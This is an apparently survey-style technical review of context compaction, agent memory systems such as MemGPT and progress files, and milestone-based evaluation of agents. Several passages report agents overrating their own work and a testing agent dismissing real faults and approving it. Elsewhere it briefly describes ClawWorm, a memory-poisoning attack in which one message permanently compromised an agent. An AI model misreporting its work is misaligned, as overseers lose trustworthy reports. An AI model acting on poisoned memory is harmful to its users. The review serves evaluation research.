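Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues in *Slipstream*, measured accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew longer, even though the text still contained all the relevant information. Recent agents seem to lose much less on common benchmark tasks. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks with the full history and with compaction. In the compaction runs, the model summarized its work whenever the context reached a threshold, and the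 harness started a new conversation from the original task and the summary.

The table gives success rates in percent. The loose and tight limits on context length were 48,000 and 16,000 tokens for the first four benchmarks, 24,000 and 12,000 for BFCLv3, and 16,000 and 8,000 for τ²-bench.

| Benchmark | Opus, full history | Opus, loose limit | Opus, tight limit | GPT, full history | GPT, loose limit | GPT, tight limit |
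|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 70.0 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (300 repairs in nine languages) | 66.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 47.2 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES (824 questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
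| BFCLv3 (200 tool-use conversations) | 62.0 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
| τ²-bench (184 customer-service tasks) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

Each of the first three benchmarks had four compaction settings, which gives twelve comparisons with the full history for each model. Opus 4.5 scored higher with compaction in nine of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol in six. Keeping the full history therefore seems to have lowered Opus's scores on coding and command-line work by a few points, and GPT's by little or nothing.

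Some of the larger gains are probably chance. On SWE-bench Verified with the loose limit, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.4 compactions per run, so more than half of its runs never compacted. In those runs, the model received the same input it would have under the full-history policy. Compaction would have to raise success by about ten points in the remaining runs to explain the 4.4-point gain. With tighter limits, agents compacted more often, yet the gain was at most 0.6 points.

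A few of Opus's full-history runs may also have failed because they reached the context limit, which is a different problem from context rot. Its longest run on SWE-bench Verified reached the model's limit of 200,000 tokens, and a run at that point cannot continue without compaction.

FRAMES is the exception to the general pattern, because both models did worse with compaction at all four settings, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. The losses are small, but GPT's three-point losses at the tighter limits are larger than chance would usually produce with 824 questions. FRAMES is the benchmark closest to web research, where agents in CompAct-Bench also often failed after compaction.

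Most of these tasks were short. Opus's median full-history run was 32,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 14,000 on FRAMES. The results provide little evidence about runs whose full history would fill a million-token window.

Compaction hurt weaker models more. Belcak and colleagues also tested five open-weight models, compressed to run on a desktop machine. With a 16,000-token limit, all five did worse on SWE-bench Verified than with their full history. Four lost 3.6 to 13.4 points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests several ways of managing context, frontier models also generally gained more from these methods than open models did.

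In their most extreme test, Belcak and colleagues replaced the history after every action with a short description of the current state. The agent read the task and the description, took one action and updated the description. Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped two points to 82.4%. For tasks of this length, these two models could keep what they needed in a few thousand tokens, or find it again in the files.

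The strongest argument for short contexts is that they cost less. On three open-weight models, generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction could make Opus's runs on the six benchmarks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but this assumes that providers would charge less for short contexts. At current list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on SWE-bench Verified cost more with compaction ($184 to $203) than without it ($168), because with compaction the agent wrote more text and reused less of its stored prompt.

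### The coin-toss problem

Belcak and colleagues concede that compaction must hurt performance on some tasks. In their example, an agent uses a tool to toss a coin and later has to say how a particular toss landed. If the agent keeps tossing and its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it will eventually lose some of the results.

An agent that has only a summary to work from needs at least 100,000 bits in it to report the result of any of 100,000 fair coin tosses without error. If a model chooses each token from 200,000 possibilities, a 2,000-token summary can hold at most about 35,000 bits, so no compaction prompt can make it preserve every result.

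The proposed solution is for the harness to save every message and give the agent a tool for reading the saved record, so it can look up the toss it needs. This solves the coin-toss problem but narrows the claim, because the agent still needs its full history, though not all of it in the context at once.

The evidence for this remedy comes from separate tests on seven long-document benchmarks. Belcak and colleagues put the documents in files, and the agent searched them with ordinary commands. Compared with reading everything at once, searching changed Opus's accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT's by +1.0 to +30.9. Searching a long record can therefore work better than reading it whole, but the agents in these tests had the question from the start, so they knew what to look for.

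An agent in the middle of a job often has no such question to prompt a search. If the billing agent's summary omits the tax report, nothing prompts the agent to search its old messages before it edits the shared library. The results support short contexts for strong models on tasks of this length, but only if the agent can notice when it needs information that is no longer in its context.

### Letting the model decide when to compact

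In the experiments so far, the harness has started compaction at a fixed length. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compares this policy with letting the model decide when to start it. The runs used NOOA, an agent harness from NVIDIA, and each had a context budget between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens.

Under the harness's policy, compaction began when the context reached 80% of the budget. The harness summarized the earlier history and kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. Under the model's policy, the model could replace any range of past events with a summary. It could see how full the context was, was instructed to consider compacting only above 85%, and received a warning near the limit. NOOA archived the replaced events, and the model could retrieve them by label.

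The researchers tested four models on two benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about US federal revenue and spending, which the agent answers from a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine learning competitions.

GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most from using its own context policy. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it answered 21% of the OfficeQA questions under the harness's policy and 56% under its own. At the same budget, Kimi K3's score rose from 41% to 43% under its own policy, and it processed 41% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse under its own policy until the budget was large. For all four models, the difference between the policies shrank as the budget grew. On MLE-bench Lite, the difference was small and appeared only at the tightest budgets, probably because those tasks need far less context.

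Opus 5.5 edited its own context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models. When warned at a 64,000-token budget, it usually stopped and gave an answer, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early near its limit. GPT-6.1 Sol made the largest cuts, reducing its context by a median factor of 3.7, and retrieved archived material after 19% of those cuts.

These retrievals make GPT's improvement harder to interpret. The two policies differ in who decides when to compact, which events the summary covers, what warnings the model receives and whether it can recover the originals. The harness's policy may also work poorly on OfficeQA at small budgets, because ten recent events that contain long documents can take up much of 32,000 tokens. The experiment shows that the combined differences helped GPT a great deal, but not how much of the benefit came from letting the model decide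 when to compact.

In a separate test that isolates timing better, Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction to wait until 85% of the budget was used before compacting. At a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi's median first compaction moved from 84% of the budget to 29%, or about 37,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek's moved from 83% to 40%. At budgets of 128,000 and above, both models scored about eight points lower than under the harness's policy. Opus also began compacting early, at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token budget, but its accuracy did not change noticeably. Early compaction can therefore discard useful text while there is still plenty of room, though some models lose little accuracy. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may explain the habit, since Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long attempts.

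A small budget simulates a long task only by making the agent compact often. It doesn't add steps that depend on earlier ones or give early mistakes more time to affect later work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* traced most of the decline on longer tasks to the number of dependent steps. Devoto and colleagues acknowledge this limit of small budgets. They also note that the harness deleted the oldest events and retried when a request exceeded the budget, so some of the low scores may reflect those deletions.

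### The summary writer and training with summaries

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model writes its summaries. They ran GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and changed only the summary writer. The agent solved 55.5% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own, and 49.0% with those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. There was only about one summary per run, so in most cases the 6.5-point difference between the two Qwen models came from a single summary. An evaluator who uses a stronger model to write summaries may therefore measure a success rate that the tested model could not reach alone.

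Li and colleagues then trained models to work with compaction through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. Ordinary training rewards only the model's actions, but CompactionRL also rewards the summaries it writes during the task if the finished work passes its tests. The researchers did not grade summaries separately because they doubted that they could specify in advance which details a later step would need.

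The trained models were compared under two policies. Under compaction, the context held up to 80,000 tokens and the harness could compact it up to three times. Under the other policy, the agent kept its full history in a 160,000-token window. The table shows the success rates of GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, on the same 200 repairs and on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training | Repairs, compaction | Repairs, full history | Terminal tasks, compaction | Terminal tasks, full history |
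|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 59.5% | 21.3% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with full histories | 62.8% | 64.0% | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 61.8% | 26.2% | 24.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, compaction made almost no difference. After CompactionRL, the model scored 4.6 points higher on repairs with summaries than with its full history. That difference is well beyond the variation between repeated runs, but the two-point difference on terminal tasks is not. The compacted runs could use more text in total, up to four windows of 80,000 tokens, but this had not helped the model before the training. Which policy does better can therefore depend on the kind of context the model was trained with.

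Ordinary training can make compaction harmful. Before training, compaction raised GLM-4.7-Flash's success rate on repairs from 47.3% to 50.5%. After the model was trained on uncompacted runs in a 64,000-token window, compaction lowered the rate from 52.5% to 48.2%. The larger model did not show this problem.

To test whether the gains came from writing better summaries or from using summaries better, Li and colleagues trained versions that worked with compaction but received no reward for the summary text. On software repair, these versions achieved most of the improvement, reaching 64.5% with GLM-4.5-Air compared with 66.4% for the full method. On terminal tasks, they improved little or not at all. Practice at continuing from a summary seems to explain most of the gain in software repair, while terminal tasks seem to have also needed better summaries. Summaries became longer and more detailed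 when training included a reward for them, and shorter when it did not.

Z.AI used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, so the method is now used outside research experiments. For a model trained this way, continuing with the full history is still the right control for measuring what a summary changes, but it may underestimate what the model can do in its usual harness.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

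Training improves summaries in general, but an individual summary can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues designed *Slipstream* to catch bad summaries before the agent depends on them. Normally, the agent stops while the compactor writes a summary, then continues from that summary. The agent's later behaviour is a poor test of the summary, because an agent misled by a mistake acts consistently with it.

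Slipstream avoids this by letting the agent continue from the original context while the compactor works. On average, the agent takes 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in software repair before the summary is ready. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent relied on in those steps and whether it would lead to the same plan. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the harness adopts it and adds the new steps. Otherwise, Slipstream repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

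Chen and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 points in software repair and by 1.3 to 4.6 points in web research. It also cut the time per task by 11.3% to 39.7%, because the agent no longer waited for the compactor.

The judge appears to be responsible for the improvement, because a version that worked in parallel but accepted every summary was faster than ordinary compaction but no more accurate. The judge did not need to be a strong model. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, two judges with 2 and 3 billion parameters raised success by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

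The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in software repair, but this could still explain gains that large because each run had several summaries. The default threshold was about a fifth of the length of an average full run, so agents compacted repeatedly. With five compactions per run and an 8% rejection rate, about a third of runs would contain at least one rejection.

Chen and colleagues did not run the agents with their full history, so it is unclear how much of the loss from compaction Slipstream recovers. The compaction thresholds in software repair were extremely low, at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so compaction may do more harm there than in normal use.

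The method can detect only errors that matter within the next few steps. In the billing job, the judge might accept a summary that omits the tax report, because the agent can open and edit the invoice module without knowing about the report.

### A failure that training did not reveal

Compaction can also fail outright without stopping the agent. In the *T1* training campaign, nearly all attempts at a full summary failed because the requested summary length did not fit the context budget. Agents repeated finished work, and more runs reached their time limit.

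The training software kept producing attempts and rewards as usual, so nothing in the process identified the problem. Runs got longer, but an agent may take more turns because it is doing useful extra work, because the reward encourages repetition, or because it has forgotten what it did. The researchers point out that penalizing long runs would have left the memory failure in place.

This accident happened in one campaign, and there were no matching runs with working summaries, so it can't show how many tasks the agents failed because of it. It does show that a run labelled "compaction" may work quite differently from what the label suggests. In a long evaluation, the success rate alone might not reveal such a failure, so an evaluator would also have to check how often the compactor produced a usable summary and whether agents repeated finished work afterwards.

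### Context policies in long safety evaluations

The longest evaluations of dangerous capabilities depend on compaction because the agents generate far more text than fits in a window. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task, and a compaction tool kept the context within a fixed window. Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens to its context per turn, and each call counts the whole history toward the token budget. Without compaction, the agent would fill a 200,000-token window after 40 turns, having used only about 4 million of the 50 million tokens.

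About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. AISI says it cannot determine precisely how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it. These figures also don't compare one compaction method with another.

In UK AISI's "The Last Ones", an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and some runs had a budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI, and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied and had not levelled off. These runs show that agents can make progress over very long attacks, but a bad summary could still have caused some of the failures.

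A later UK AISI study, *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, combining larger token budgets, compaction and repeated attempts at submitting an answer. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a current model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Compaction probably made some of that increase possible, but we cannot tell from these two figures how the horizon would change with a different compactor and the same budget.

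METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared whole harnesses in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and a simpler harness, ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and another simpler harness, Triframe. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, tell the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks, and have been optimized for their own developers' models. Any difference in time horizon could come from these features as easily as from how each harness shortens the history.

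Differences in compaction can also affect comparisons between models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of agents that attack and defend computer systems, used Inspect's automatic compaction strategy, so its models' scores may differ partly because they used different compaction methods.

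## Scratchpad files and MemGPT-style memory

A handoff summary replaces the history, so any fact the compactor leaves out disappears from the agent's context. Storing information outside the context window guards against this. The agent can write notes in a file and read them at the start of the next session, or the harness can save every message and give the agent a tool for searching them. Both methods help only if the right information gets back into the context before the agent needs it.

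### How MemGPT works

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a method from operating systems. When programs need more working memory than a computer has, the operating system moves some of their data to disk and brings it back when a program needs it. MemGPT treats the context window as the working memory and a database as the disk.

In MemGPT, the model can read only the *main context*, which has three parts. Fixed instructions describe the memory system and the functions for using it. The *working context* is a small block of notes that the model edits by calling functions. The *message queue* holds recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the front. Everything else is kept outside the context window, in *recall storage*, which contains every past message, and *archival storage*, which contains documents and notes of any length.

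The system runs as follows:

1. When a message arrives, the software adds it to the queue, saves a copy in recall storage and calls the model. It also saves the model's output.
2. When the context reaches a set level, such as 70% of the window, the software inserts a "memory pressure" warning. The model can then copy important information into the working context or the archive.
3. When the window is full, the software removes old messages from the queue, for example half a window's worth. It writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages.
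4. To recover something, the model calls a search function. The software adds the results to the end of the queue, one page at a time so that they don't overfill the window.
5. The model can attach a flag to a function call that makes the software run it again immediately, so it can follow one search with another. Without the flag, the software waits for the next event, such as a user message.

If a function call fails, for example, because the model tried to add a note to a full working context, the software returns the error to the model, which can then try something else.

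MemGPT therefore still compacts its history, and each summary still builds on the last, but the software automatically saves the original messages. Only the model can start a search for them.

### The original experiments

Packer and colleagues first tested recall of past conversations. They asked one question about the content of each chat, which had five sessions of about a dozen messages each. A language model wrote the questions and was instructed to make them unanswerable without the old chat. Another model marked the answers generously. The models tested without MemGPT had only a summary of the five sessions.

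| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The gain is large, but the comparison favours MemGPT in two ways. MemGPT's instructions were to give its best guess, while the other models' were to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information. The other models also relied on a summary they didn't need. Packer and colleagues estimate about 50 tokens per message, so 60 messages would take roughly 3,000 tokens, and even GPT-4's window held 8,192. The experiment shows that searching the original text beats relying on a lossy summary, but not whether it beats reading the whole conversation, which no model did.

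In a second test, the models answered 50 questions using Wikipedia articles. The ordinary models received a fixed number of search results, while MemGPT could keep requesting more. This should have been a large advantage, because the relevant article often ranked below the first dozen results, but MemGPT often stopped before seeing all the results.

A third test used 140 pairs of random identifiers, in which looking up one identifier could return another that the model also had to look up. Without MemGPT, the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had fallen to zero by three extra lookups. With MemGPT, GPT-4 handled up to four without any loss. The newer GPT-4 Turbo had the same stored data and search function but began to fail at two because it made too few lookups.

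These models are now very old, so the results are useful mainly as early evidence that a memory system's performance depends on how persistently the model searches.

Later systems differ mostly in what writes the memory and when. According to *ThinkFlow* (2026), Mem0 extracts facts from each exchange and then decides whether to add, change, delete or ignore them, while A-Mem turns exchanges into short notes with tags and keywords. *Context Cartography* (2026) describes how Letta, the successor to MemGPT, keeps its most important notes in the context at all times and reorganizes the rest in the background. Letta can also keep earlier versions of its memory, so a bad edit doesn't have to destroy the original.

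Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a similar background process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions on a schedule and edits the stored memories. A process that runs after a session has an advantage over the agent working in it, because the complete record shows which facts mattered. But its edits come too late for an agent that needs one of those facts during the session.

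### Progress files, task lists and version control

A simpler method is to have the agent record its progress in a file that the next session reads first. Anthropic's post on context engineering gives the example of Claude playing *Pokémon*, where it kept a count of its training steps, maps of places it had explored and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. After each context reset, Claude read its notes and carried on. It developed the maps without instructions on how to organize its memory. The post does not report how far Claude would have got without the notes.

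Anthropic also sells a *memory tool* that lets a model view, create, edit, rename and delete files in storage the developer supplies. According to He, compaction starts at a token threshold, but the memory tool runs only when the model calls it. The developer can tell the model what to record, but the model decides when to write and how to word it.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agants* applies this approach to building software over many sessions. According to VentureBeat, two failures prompted the design. Agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving the next agent to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an agent would see that much of the work was done and declare the job finished.

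Anthropic's solution uses a different prompt for the first session. In that session, an *initializer agent* prepares the project for all the agents that follow. A talk page from AI Engineer (2026), a conference, lists what it creates:

- a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests
- a progress file
- a Git repository, which stores the code and a history of every saved change
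- a script that starts the program

In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the Git history, makes some progress and leaves an update for the next session. The feature list helps keep the agent from stopping too early by showing which features haven't passed. Anthropic stores the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format.

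Git records the changes an agent committed, with a short message about each. It normally doesn't record failed commands or designs the agent rejected before writing any code. At the end of stage two of the billing job, the Git history contains nothing new, so a warning to leave the shared library alone would have to go in the progress file.

In a later harness, Anthropic had agents use files to agree on what to build. Before each round of work, one agent proposed the features and how to test them, and another reviewed the proposal. The agreement for one round, which covered the level editor in a tool for making video games, had 27 criteria. A later agent can learn from such a file what counts as finished, which an account of completed work may not include.

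### Experiments with and without notes

A researcher could measure how much notes help in later sessions by having two groups of agents write them, then deleting the file in one group before the next session. Both groups would continue from the same code with the same model and the same number of tokens. If only one group wrote notes, the result would also include any benefit from writing them, because writing a plan down may improve an agent's work even if nobody reads the file afterwards.

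Anthropic's comparisons were less controlled. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a game maker, once as a single agent and once in the harness with several agents. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced a playable one. But the harness run cost over 20 times as much and also had a planner and a separate agent that tested the work, so the comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

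Anthropic then tried to simplify the harness. Its first attempt removed so much that the results got worse, and it could not tell which parts had mattered. It then removed one part at a time, including the division into rounds, but it also moved to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The planner and the tester still helped on work that the model could not do reliably alone, but these experiments did not isolate the effect of the notes.

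The single-action experiment by Belcak and colleagues holds more variables constant. The agent worked from a short description that it rewrote after every action. On Terminal-Bench, as on software repairs, it did about as well with the description as with the full history. Opus 4.5 solved 51.8% of the 89 tasks with the description and 47.2% with the full history, a difference of about four tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.3% with the description and 87.6% with the full history, a difference of about three tasks.

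The experiment doesn't show how much the notes helped, because it didn't test agents with neither notes nor history. Such agents might have done fairly well on software repairs, as agents without history did in CompAct-Bench. Agents without history did far worse on web research, so notes probably help more there.

### Four points of failure

A stored fact changes what an agent does only if someone or something wrote it down, the record is correct, the agent finds it and the agent acts on it. As probabilities,

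P(used) = P(written) × P(correct | written) × P(found | written, correct) × P(acted on | written, correct, found).

When the harness loads a progress file at the start of every session, the agent doesn't have to search for what the file contains, but it may have left something out when writing it. A complete log leaves out very little, but the agent has to search it.

An agent may fail to write down a fact because it had no reason to think the fact would matter. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Compaction can also happen before the agent has written its notes. In a demonstration by He, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was to read eight long reviews about animals used in ageing research, in two batches of four, and record a note after each batch. The second batch pushed the context past the compaction threshold, and compaction replaced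 the documents with a summary before the agent had recorded its note. The summary correctly listed the note as unfinished, but the published log then shows only two searches and a final answer, with no second note and no reopened document. If the log is complete, the agent wrote about those four animals from the summary, a few search excerpts and its general knowledge.

A warning like MemGPT's would not always prevent this. In He's run, the first batch took the context from 1,129 tokens to 166,103 in one step. A 150,000-token window would have gone from almost empty to overfull with no step in between at which a warning could help.

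An agent can record its progress incorrectly because it misjudges its own work. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. If an agent marks a broken feature as finished, the next agent has no reason to revisit it. The feature list therefore depends on tests, and the later harness had a separate agent click through the running program.

An attacker can also write to an agent's memory. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes ClawWorm, an attack on OpenClaw in which a single message started a chain of events that permanently compromised the agent and could spread to others. The attack worked partly because OpenClaw loaded its configuration files unconditionally. Loading a progress file every time helps an agent find its notes, but it also makes any false entries in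 the file hard to avoid.

An agent may fail to find a correct record because the search ranks it too low, as in the Wikipedia test, or because the agent never searches. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the second problem "memory blindness". The agent doesn't know the fact is in storage, so it has no reason to look. An evaluator can easily mistake this for a missing record, since the agent behaves the same way in both cases. The survey recommends detailed logs of memory operations, which would show what the agent stored, what it searched for and what came back.

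Finally, an agent can have a fact in its context and still fail to act on it. In early runs of Anthropic's harness, the testing agent found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. In the experiments on lost instructions, gpt-oss-120b often chose the forbidden action even with the instruction in its history. More storage would not have helped in either case.

### A failed command that only the log contains

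Suppose the billing agent has written its fix and runs the full set of tests. One test tries to contact a payment server that the agent can't reach, so the command hangs for 30 minutes before the harness stops it. The agent works out that it should skip the payment test, but compaction starts before it can do so. The summary reads: "The fix is in the invoice module. Next, run the tests." The log still has the command, the timeout and the name of the server.

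The obvious next step for the agent is to run the same command. To avoid that, it must do several things:

1. It has to know that a log exists and that it can search it.
2. It has to search before running the tests, although the summary gives no hint of trouble and running tests is routine.
3. Its query has to match the entry. Searching for the exact command would work. Searching for "known problems" might not, because the entry contains neither word, and a search for "tests" could return dozens of successful runs first.
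4. It has to judge whether the failure still applies. If someone has since connected the payment server, the agent should run the full set after all.
5. It has to change the command so that it skips the payment test.

The second step is the least likely to happen without help. The table uses invented figures to compare the log with a progress file that the agent reads at the start of each session. In this example, the agent searches the log half the time, and a search finds the entry 80% of the time.

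| What has to happen | Progress file | Log with a search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Something records the failure | 60% | 100% |
| The record is correct | 95% | 100% |
| The agent sees the record | 100% | 40% |
| The agent acts on it | 90% | 90% |
| The agent avoids repeating the command | 51% | 36% |

The complete record does worse here than the incomplete one. The log already contains everything, so better storage can't improve its result, but a cue could. If the summary had included "one test command timed out, see log entry 212", the agent would have known that there was something to find and where to find it. The harness could also compare every new command with earlier failures and show the agent any match. If that always worked, the agent would avoid the mistake 90% of the time.

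If the agent repeats the command, it loses 30 minutes, but it learns from the second timeout what the summary left out. It may then search the log for the cause. An agent can recover many lost facts this way, but it has to repeat the mistake first. That would be unacceptable if the first command had failed halfway through sending invoices to customers, because repeating it would send some invoices twice.

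Some harnesses routinely leave cues. The survey of context compression calls a method *recoverable* if it keeps a way to retrieve the original. Manus, a general-purpose agent, can drop the text of a web page while keeping its address. OpenHands inserts a marker where it has condensed the history and never alters the underlying record. Clearing old tool results also leaves cues, since the agent can still see which files it opened. In NVIDIA's study of models that managed their own context, the archived events also had labels.

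A saved transcript provides a weaker cue, because the agent can infer from the file's existence only that it could look something up, not that the test command failed. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's agent that can read its pre-compaction history through a virtual file. The author is satisfied with the result, but adds that most of the company's workflows don't need a large context anyway.

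### Recall benchmarks and agent tasks

The most common way to evaluate a memory system is to store some conversations and ask questions about them, as Packer and colleagues did. Each question guides the model's search and often contains the right search terms, as in the long-document evaluations that Belcak and colleagues ran. The billing agent has no such question to guide its search before it runs the tests.

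Models can have much more trouble finding a fact in a long input when the question doesn't share its wording. The survey describes NoLiMa, a long-input test in which the question and the relevant fact have no important words in common. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-input scores. These were 2025 models reading the text directly, so the figures don't apply to current models with search tools. But they suggest that a benchmark whose questions repeat the wording of the stored facts will overstate how well a model finds facts in ordinary work.

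He's demonstration shows how specific such questions can be. It checked whether the compaction summary contained three main facts from the reviews and three details from their appendices. All three main facts appeared to be there, but none of the details were. The result is rough because the check only looked for short strings such as "18", which could match by accident. One of the lost details was a measurement for liver tissue, and the question about it named the appendix table. An agent asked that question would know which kind of document to reopen, but an agent writing a comparison of the animals would not know that the measurement was missing.

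Agent tasks also demand more than recall questions once the relevant fact is in context. A recall question usually has one short answer, which doesn't affect any later step. In τ²-bench, one of the benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues used, an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. It passes only if it satisfies the request and leaves the database in the correct state. It may have to combine something the customer said early on with a rule and a later tool result, and a wrong action can change what it has to do next.

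A high recall score still shows that the system stored the facts and that the model can retrieve them when asked, which rules out some causes of failure. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent can often get the same information from its files. Recall scores don't measure how often the agent would search without being asked a question.

In one test, Packer and colleagues gave MemGPT no question and had it open a new conversation with a message that drew on stored information about the user. With GPT-4, its messages scored 0.868 for similarity to the facts in the user's profile, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people. They found that storing information in the working context, the part of MemGPT's memory that is always in the model's input, was essential for this. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would have searched for those facts if they had been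 only in the database.

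## Tests of stage-by-stage estimates against complete runs

Summaries, notes and searchable logs all affect how often an agent completes the next stage of a task, so an evaluator who tests stages separately has to choose the text and environment each trial starts from. To check whether that choice distorts the result, researchers can estimate a task's success rate from the stage trials and compare it with the rate in complete runs.

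### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They wanted to know, among other things, whether a model could do the tasks an AI system would need to spread on its own, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Complete successes were rare, so they divided tasks into milestones that the agent had to pass in a fixed order. As in the billing job, the estimate for the whole task is the product of the success rates at each milestone.

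Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that the method makes estimates more precise. If the true success rate is *p*, the variance of an estimate from *N* complete runs, divided by *p*², is

(1/*N*) × (1/*p* − 1).

With *N* trials at each of *n* milestones, whose success rates are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is approximately

(1/*N*) × [(1/*p*₁ − 1) + … + (1/*p*ₙ − 1)],

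which is never larger. For a task that agents complete once in 400 runs, the first expression is 399/*N*. Two equally hard milestones reduce it to 38/*N*, eight to about 9/*N* and sixteen to about 7/*N*, so the first few milestones bring most of the benefit.

A precise estimate can still be wrong if the seeds don't represent the files and records with which agents actually reach a milestone.

### What the agent sees at a later milestone

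According to Højmark and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues used a human-written "golden" solution to start each trial as if the agent had already completed the earlier milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trials as ten runs from a prepared state at each milestone. Neither account mentions a summary.

The agent therefore started in an environment that a person had prepared, but the two accounts leave open whether it also read the person's steps as its own history, though it may well have. Phuong and colleagues also used the golden solutions to calculate how likely the model was to write each action and piece of reasoning itself, given everything before it. That calculation requires a solution written as an agent's record, and an evaluator could put the same record in the context at a later milestone.

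### Ten tasks with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct comparison. GPT-4o attempted six and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. Both models are now very old, but the experiment tests the method's arithmetic more than the models' ability.

For each task, the researchers did 100 complete runs and 100 trials per milestone. Their seeds came from the model itself. They saved the full text of every trial that passed the first milestone, along with the number of messages the agent had left. Each trial of the second milestone continued from a randomly chosen one of these records, and later milestones worked the same way.

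They graded the complete runs twice. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The looser rule counted only the final answer. The upper limit in the table is the top of the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestones | Complete runs, strict | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Complete runs, final answer only |
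|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
| Time a marathon runner's trip to the Moon | 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| Write a number sequence script and reuse its output | 3 | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% |
| Find who gave no Secret Santa gift | 3 | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
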